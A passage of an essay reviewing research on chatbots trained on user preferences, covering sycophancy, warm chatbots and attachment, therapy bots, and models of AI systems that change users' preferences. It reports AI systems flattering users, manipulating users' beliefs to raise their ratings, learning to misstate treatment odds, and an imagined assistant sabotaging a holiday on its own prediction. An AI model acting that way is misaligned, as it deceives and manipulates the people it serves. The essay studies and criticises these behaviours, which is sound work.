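Asking people directly which answers they like doesn't avoid the problem, because they usually rate an answer straight after reading it, before they can know whether it helped. If a chatbot advises a woman to leave her husband and she rates the advice that evening, its makers learn how she felt about it but not how the next year went. *Position* points out that companies rarely follow users for long enough to find out, and that even if they did, it would be hard to work out which of many conversations had made the difference. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds that training on preferences doesn't favour any particular values, so the method itself doesn't ensure that the preferences it learns match what helps people flourish.

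OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

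The incident suggests that people reward flattery, but it can't show what flattery does to them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared the answers of 11 language models with those of people, and found that the models approved of users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often. They also took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

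Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot in eight rounds of live chat. Half the chatbots approved of what the person had done, and half disapproved. People who talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

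In the other two experiments, people imagined being in somebody else's quarrel, and some of them believed that a person had written the advice. Those people trusted the advice more, but approval affected their judgement about as much as it affected the others'. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

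These experiments show that people can prefer an answer that makes them less likely to mend a friendship. They don't show that the answer made anyone's life worse, because the researchers measured intentions and didn't follow the participants afterwards. The researchers also compared approval only with disapproval. They had tried to write neutral answers, but readers often took those as approval.

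Depressed people might react differently, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose Leah tells a chatbot that she has cancelled on her friends again because they only invite her out of pity. An approving chatbot would tell her that she was right to put herself first, which might comfort her and lead her to stay at home next time too. But if she says that she is a burden to everyone, it might be kind to disagree, since simply agreeing would be cruel. The research on self-verification suggests that some depressed people might rate the cruel answer as more honest. Training a model to agree less could help Leah in the first conversation, but whether it helped in the second would depend on what the model disagreed with.

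### Ratings from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked at what people do outside experiments. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, without reading users' messages themselves. They looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one common pattern, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and then apparently sent them unchanged.

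Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, the risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as a life crisis or suicidal thoughts. A smaller group of users relied on Claude for almost everything, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. For a person too depressed to decide, an answer could really help, and the researchers accept that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't always harmful.

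Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user had come to believe something false, but it was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values. These users had often sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, and some said "It wasn't me."

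Ratings can evidently pick up harm that people have noticed by the time they rate a response, but they miss harm that people discover later or never recognise. If Leah asks a chatbot to write a message ending a friendship, she may rate the draft highly and later regret sending it, and the company will have recorded only the high rating.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only some users gave ratings, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Someone in a crisis may also give a thumbs-up out of relief at being able to talk at all. The software also sometimes misclassified conversations.

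Another test gives some reason to doubt that high ratings always lead to worse models. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement. For each, they generated 32 answers and used a preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. If the preference model had favoured answers that took over people's judgement, such answers should have become more common as the samples grew. Their frequency hardly changed, so the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it didn't favour these answers as users did.

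### Liking it less and missing it more

A rating given once also can't show how someone's feelings about a chatbot will change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal calculations. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either the participant's own life or British politics.

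The researchers measured how much people enjoyed the conversations separately from how attached they became, because people can want something without liking it. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they got used to the cold ones. They never rated the warm versions as clearly more helpful.

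Participants grew more attached to the chatbot in the meantime. The sadness they reported when conversations ended rose by nearly 2 points a week on average, and rose faster among people with a warm version. Yet their sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and it also declined faster with the warm versions. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to people's mental and social well-being.

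A company that compared the versions after one conversation would choose a warm one, even though most of its advantage disappears within a month and people miss it more when it is gone. The median model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than the neutral version in the trial, and among 100 models from 2023 to 2025, the newer ones tended to be warmer.

The results are less clear about whether this kind of attachment is bad for people. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad to lose things that were good for them. In a happy marriage, too, excitement fades while attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a good relationship also come to feel better understood, whereas these participants felt less understood. That is reasonable, but finding no benefit is different from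 finding harm. The participants were also a cross-section of the population, and many may already have felt well enough that they had little room to improve. The trial doesn't show what four weeks with a warm chatbot would do for someone as isolated as Leah.

### Chatbots that helped

Other trials have found that chatbots make people feel better, including people who are depressed. In 2017 Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 young adults to Woebot, a chatbot that guided them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, or to an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen in the Woebot group but not in the other. Woebot mostly followed a script, unlike today's language models.

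Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which does use a language model, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use it immediately, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6 points in four weeks, compared with fewer than 3 on the waiting list. The difference remained at eight weeks, when the trial ended. Being on a waiting list can be discouraging, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, but a difference that large would matter to a depressed person.

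Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, the benefit appeared day after day. People also underestimated how much the companion would help, so some lonely people might refuse one for the same reason Ruth may be refusing the choir.

General advice from a chatbot seems to have less effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about their health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues note that this research, like Kirk's, found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being. In another experiment that *Tailored to you* describes, few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

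These results can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Therabot's developers trained it on conversations that experts had written to show good therapy, and gave it to people who wanted treatment. Kirk and colleagues gave a general-purpose model to people who mostly didn't need treatment, and varied how warm it was, not how well it treated anyone. Therabot's success shows that a language model can help depressed people when its makers decide in advance what counts as helping, but not that they could have learned this from users' ratings. If they retrained Therabot to get as many thumbs-up as possible, it might push patients less to do exercises they dislike, and the trial's results would no longer apply to it.

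Everyone in these trials had also agreed to take part, and Ruth would probably have said no. Ratings come from a similarly selected group, since people who try a chatbot once and close it seldom explain why. Someone who refuses help may therefore leave very little data, and a system trained on other people's data will have to infer what she wants from what they wanted.

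## What should AI systems that learn preferences aim at?

Even if an AI assistant knew exactly what its users wanted, including users like Ruth who refuse help and leave little data behind, its makers would still have to decide which wants it should act on. An unhappy woman may want one thing tonight, approve of another when she thinks it over, and want something else once she is well. The assistant can also affect which of these she comes to want.

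### Current preferences

An assistant that aimed to satisfy Leah's current preferences would stop suggesting visits as soon as it was sure she would rather stay in. That might leave her lonely, but nobody would overrule her, and if she changed her mind, the assistant would act on her new preference.

People also have current preferences about the future, and these can conflict with what they want later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then changes her mind and tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant has to break one of her instructions, much as doctors do when a patient refuses the treatment she asked for in a self-binding directive.

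In another version of the story, the makers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly and does end up satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

### When the assistant changes the user

Engineers usually give an AI system one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward depend on a person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If we ignore the outside world, $R_\theta(a)$ is the score she gives action $a$ when her state of mind is $\theta$. The action may also change $\theta$, so she can give the same action a low score beforehand and a high one afterwards.

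Suppose the assistant acts on each of $H$ days. Her state of mind is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ on day $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end. Engineers could ask the assistant to maximise any of these totals:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{initial preferences:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \\
\text{moment-to-moment preferences:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \\
\text{final preferences:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)
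\end{aligned}$$

While depressed, Nora would rather stay depressed, but she would love a recovered life once she had it. Suppose her assistant either leaves her alone or presses her to see people each day, and she scores these two actions the same way she scored the two lives.

| | Leave her alone | Press her to see people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging while depressed | −3 | −5 |
| Judging while recovered | −6 | 7 |

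Suppose also that she wakes up recovered after a day with people and depressed after a day alone. Real depression doesn't work like this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. If she starts out depressed, the totals after ten days are as follows.

| Preferences that count | Always leave her alone | Always press her |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial | −30 | −50 |
| Moment to moment | −30 | 58 |
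| Final | −30 | 70 |

An assistant that follows Nora's initial preferences will leave her alone for as long as it runs. Asking her again every month wouldn't help, because she would still be depressed and give the same answer. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If its user, Charlie, approves of his unhealthy thinking when engineers record his preferences, the chatbot may encourage that thinking, even if he would later have questioned it.

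The other two targets reward the assistant for changing Nora. On the moment-to-moment target, pressing her loses 2 points on the first day, which she scores at −5 instead of −3, and gains 10 points on every later day. The same arithmetic can reward a harmful change, though this one looks good for Nora. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. A system that goes by his moment-to-moment preferences will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that goes by his final preferences will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because it counts only the scores he gives as a believer.

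Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also describe a case in which the change was welcome, so we can't tell recovery from manipulation by the numbers alone. We object to what happens to Bob because of what he comes to believe and how he comes to believe it.

They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind and no way back from the second. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that follows her moment-to-moment preferences will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making it plan only a day ahead would remove some of these incentives, but not all. For example, a recommender system with a short horizon may offer clickbait, which gets clicks today but later erodes users' trust in the site.

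The moment-to-moment target resembles Bykvist's way of judging whether Nora would be better off if she recovered. It is riskier to give this target to a machine that can shape her attitudes, because the machine can do well by making her easy to please. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) concludes that economists can't always treat people's choices as independent evidence of their welfare when an AI system has helped create the wants behind them.

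A person's later preferences can also depend on how she came to be in her situation. *Models of preferences in distant situations* gives the example of someone who becomes poor and may want different things depending on whether the cause was medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. Similarly, Nora might be glad to have recovered through treatment she chose, but resent having recovered because a machine wore her down.

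### Eight targets compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets in all. Applied to Nora's numbers, their definitions give these results.

| What the assistant goes by | What it does to Nora |
|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | Leaves her alone |
| Her preferences at each moment | Presses her |
| Her final preferences | Presses her |
| The preferences she would have had each day without the assistant | Leaves her alone |
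| Her preferences at each moment, but without altering how they would have developed | Leaves her alone |
| Her preferences today, with no thought for tomorrow | Leaves her alone |
| The preferences of one state of mind that the designers pick | Depends on their pick |
| A plan that no state of mind she could be in ranks below doing nothing | Leaves her alone |

The last target, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is meant to allow only influence that is clearly good. It would let an assistant help someone like Ruth, whose depressed and recovered selves might both want the help. But any possible self can veto the influence, so the assistant couldn't help Nora, whose depressed self would object.

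Acting on someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every day of it at −10.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight targets and concludes that each either risks influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. The paper uses toy examples and no data from real users, so it can't show how often either problem would arise in practice. It also assumes that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how these would change, so better data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Its model has no direct way to represent a person's wishes about being changed,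 and including them may help. One depressed man may hope that somebody will talk him into treatment, while another would consider it an intrusion.

### What the user would endorse

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows for such wishes. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution asks Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. The document describes what Anthropic wants and isn't evidence of how Claude behaves.

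Suppose Ruth talks to a chatbot every evening. She wants to be well and to lose her reluctance to go out, so she would probably not endorse a habit that kept her at home. The chatbot could keep her company and still ask about the choir. The test is less useful for a woman who believes she deserves to suffer, because she might endorse relying on a chatbot that agreed with her. Anthropic's document also tells Claude to consider whether it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. This might protect her, but Claude would need some idea of her interest that doesn't come from what she endorses.

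A chatbot can't observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so it has to predict it. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on how AI systems should handle people's inner conflicts, describes a user who asks an AI assistant to choose a nice holiday for him and his partner. After simulating years of his private thoughts, the assistant concludes that he really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Most people would be outraged, even if the prediction was right. If an assistant thinks Ruth would endorse going to the choir, it can ask her whether she would rather than act on its prediction.

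### A chain of approved changes

Reflection can also go on for many steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, objected to it in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) with a story about himself.

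In the story, Armstrong wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself care more about other people. The second Armstrong extends his concern to animals, and the third decides to care equally about every sentient creature. The fourth can't say exactly what counts as sentient, so he includes all living things. The line between living and non-living things isn't clear either, so his successors come to value everything worthwhile, and then everything. The seventh Armstrong is distressed that animals destroy each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to end all life and preserve the objects that are left. Each Armstrong approved of becoming the next, but the first would be appalled by the last.

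A similar chain could start from loneliness. A man tells his assistant that he wants to mind less when friends forget to invite him, and it helps him become less bothered about parties. Now calmer, he thinks it would be sensible to depend less on his friends. Once he does, he decides he would like to depend on nobody. Eventually he wants nothing from anyone and has no further requests. At the start, he only wanted to be hurt less often, and he might have been horrified to learn that he would stop caring about his friends.

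Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary conversation in which someone tells a young AI system that extrapolation shouldn't work like this. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. Other readers disagreed about which step it was. One chose the first because "more altruistic" was too vague a wish to build on, and another chose the last because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

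A simple rule would let the first self reject the whole chain if he disliked where it ended. This would stop the lonely man from becoming indifferent to everyone, but it would also block some improvements. One reader pointed out that a committed racist would never approve of a future self who wasn't racist. Nora would reject her recovery for the same reason. The reader suggested allowing only two or three steps at a time. That would limit how far a person can drift before someone checks, but it wouldn't help decide which changes are improvements.

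Some readers thought the problem lay in Armstrong's particular steps. If each new self reasoned better than the last, he should notice a bad argument and refuse to act on it. The first self may also object only because he hasn't yet heard the arguments. This reply is reasonable when people change their minds because they have learned something. It is less reassuring when their moods or their assistants' incentives cause the change, since each new self may then be further from the first without being any wiser.

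### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong later proposed a way to build on people's own meta-preferences, and explained it in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The system would start from small comparisons that people make in their heads, such as preferring to see a film with a friend rather than alone, and combine them into one overall ranking. By default, it would add up preferences about the world, but combine preferences about what kind of person to be so that none of them lost too much. Strong meta-preferences could override these defaults.

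This works well for Ruth, since the system could give less weight to her reluctance to go out and more to her wish to be well. It would also respect Clare's wish to keep her sombre ideals, at least if she still wanted to keep them after thinking about the misery that came with them.

Armstrong doesn't want the system to revise a person's preferences until they are all consistent. He says that someone can easily reach consistency by having hardly any preferences, and that many different people might end up with the same few simple ones. This is a danger in depression, because a man who wants nothing has no conflicting preferences, and a method that put consistency above everything else would count him as a success.

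Meta-preferences can conflict too. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that simple ways of using them only move the conflict from preferences to meta-preferences, and that a person may have several stable combinations of the two. Nora might be an example if she approved of her wish for solitude when she was depressed and of her love of company once she had recovered. Armstrong's method would need a further rule to choose between these combinations. If it used her meta-preferences at the time, it would choose solitude while she was depressed.

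Armstrong thinks gaps in people's preferences are harder to deal with than contradictions. People often have no preference about a situation they have never considered, and he would rather not take them far into situations where their moral categories break down. This is sensible advice about remaking society, but a woman who has been depressed since childhood may never have considered life without depression, and even an ordinary recovery is unfamiliar to her. Armstrong was describing a research plan, so there was no working system to test on people like her.

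### Regret, progress and a choice of mode

Companies could also judge an assistant by what happens after the conversation. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated this way. Companies would measure whether users later regretted what they had done and whether they made progress towards their goals. The user would also choose a role for the model. A concierge carries out her requests, a collaborator thinks them through with her, and a coach challenges her.

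This could change how Leah's assistant interprets her ten refusals. If she had chosen a coach and told it she wanted to see a friend twice a month, each refusal would count as a missed goal, and the coach would have a reason to ask what was stopping her.

But regret is a judgement that the user makes later, so it has the same weakness as the final preferences in Carroll and colleagues' model. An assistant could reduce Ruth's regret by helping her get treatment, or by convincing her that she never had much chance of recovery. If she had set out to get well, measuring progress towards her original goals would distinguish the two cases, because she would have made no progress in the second. But that measure is also flawed, because people sometimes have good reason to give up a goal. A company could record both regret and progress, and ask users why their goals had changed. This would help it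 notice when the two measures disagreed, but someone would still have to decide which to trust.

An optional mode also helps only those who choose it. Ruth might turn down the coach as she turned down the choir, and the mode would then mostly serve people who already wanted to change. She might choose it on a better day, but the proposal doesn't depend on that. Anderson and colleagues support the proposal with arguments rather than a trial.

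### Honesty as a limit

Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws. They mean people's aspirations for AI itself, not each user's highest ambitions. People say they want accurate and honest systems, even though they tend to reward flattery. Kazeev and Phan propose that every system, whatever its users reward, should at least solve the user's problem as competently as it can within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law. Beyond that minimum, they leave room for different values.

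Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained on outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good. Suppose a treatment works for 30 per cent of patients. If a chatbot tells 100 patients the truth, 40 start treatment and 12 recover. If it claims the treatment works for 60 per cent, 70 start and 21 recover. A company that scored the chatbot only on recoveries would train it to lie. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, rather than as one benefit to weigh against others. The chatbot may choose how to explain the odds and when to bring them up, but it may not misstate them.

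This would help Ruth if she was too pessimistic about treatment, and protect her from someone who wanted to frighten or flatter her into it. It gives little guidance on what an unhappy person should want, because the user's own goal determines what counts as solving her problem. If Clare asks for help running her farm alone, a system that helps her do that well fully meets the standard.

### Standards for a role

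In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that an AI system should simply match people's preferences. They propose that it should meet standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Human professionals already work somewhat like this. A doctor's duties differ from a secretary's, and they depend on more than what the patient wants that day.

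Leah's calendar assistant should then pass on her friends' messages and suggest visits that suit her energy, but not act as her therapist. A chatbot she had chosen for therapy could press her to do an exercise she disliked, because she had come to it for treatment. The right role for a general-purpose chatbot is less clear, because she may use it both to plan her shopping and to talk about her despair.

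Kazeev and Phan argue that a fair negotiation procedure may approve bad values if many of the participants hold them. Depressed people may also find it hard to take part, so others could end up setting the standards for them.

The Therabot trial offers some indirect support for this approach, because its developers trained the chatbot to an expert standard of good therapy. But the trial didn't test publicly negotiated standards or show what a chatbot should do for someone who declines treatment.

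### Whose idea of a good life?

A company that tells its chatbot to look beyond what users ask for has to tell it what to look for. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to help people flourish, acknowledge that this can easily become paternalism. A system may contain hidden assumptions about how to live, push people towards a narrow set of values, and present all this as kindness. Ruth's sister might misjudge what is good for Ruth, but her mistake would affect one person. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one company served them all and its chatbot was wrong about one user in a thousand, it would misjudge more than a million people. If the company believed that solitude was unhealthy, its chatbot would give the same bad advice to every user who was content to live alone.

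The makers of these systems can't avoid the question of what to aim at by claiming to be neutral. Even a chatbot trained to please people influences them, as Carroll and colleagues stress, and ignoring the influence doesn't remove it. But this doesn't show that any company is entitled to steer its users towards the life it thinks best.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that users should decide what the system helps them pursue. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person asks for help living up to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her. People who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one. This approach works well for Ruth, who has goals that her daily choices don't serve. It gives less protection to someone who never opens the settings, because the company has then chosen for her. Depression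 may also influence what a person asks for.

An assistant that misjudges a user's preferences does less harm if the user can reverse what it offers. In the model of Nora, the assistant changed her state of mind whether or not she agreed. Leah's assistant can suggest that a friend drop in for twenty minutes, and nothing happens unless she accepts. If she dislikes the visit, she can ask the friend to leave and tell the assistant not to suggest another. An offer can still become pressure if the assistant repeats it every day or waits until she is too tired to argue, so she also needs a way to stop the offers.

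The assistant can also disagree with Leah openly. Anderson and colleagues want a model that challenges a user to give a short reason, and they want the user to be able to overrule it. If Leah says that her friends invite her only out of pity, the assistant could point out that one of them has asked after her three times this month. Leah might explain why this doesn't convince her, or just say no. She would have no chance to do either if the assistant quietly moved that friend's messages to the top of her screen whenever it calculated she was likely to give in.

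The drawback of these protections is that an assistant that always accepts a refusal will leave Nora depressed, although she would have been glad to recover. Doctors accept the same outcome when a patient with capacity refuses treatment, and a chatbot has a weaker case for overriding Nora than they do. It can't examine her, it may know only what she has typed, and no court has given it the authority.

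A trial could measure the tradeoff between making people happier and respecting their preferences. Researchers could randomly assign lonely volunteers to either an ordinary assistant or a coach that argued openly and accepted refusals. At the start, the volunteers would write down what they hoped for and what kinds of persuasion they would resent. Six months later, the researchers would ask how they felt, whether they had got what they hoped for, and whether the assistant or coach had pushed them in ways they had said they would resent.
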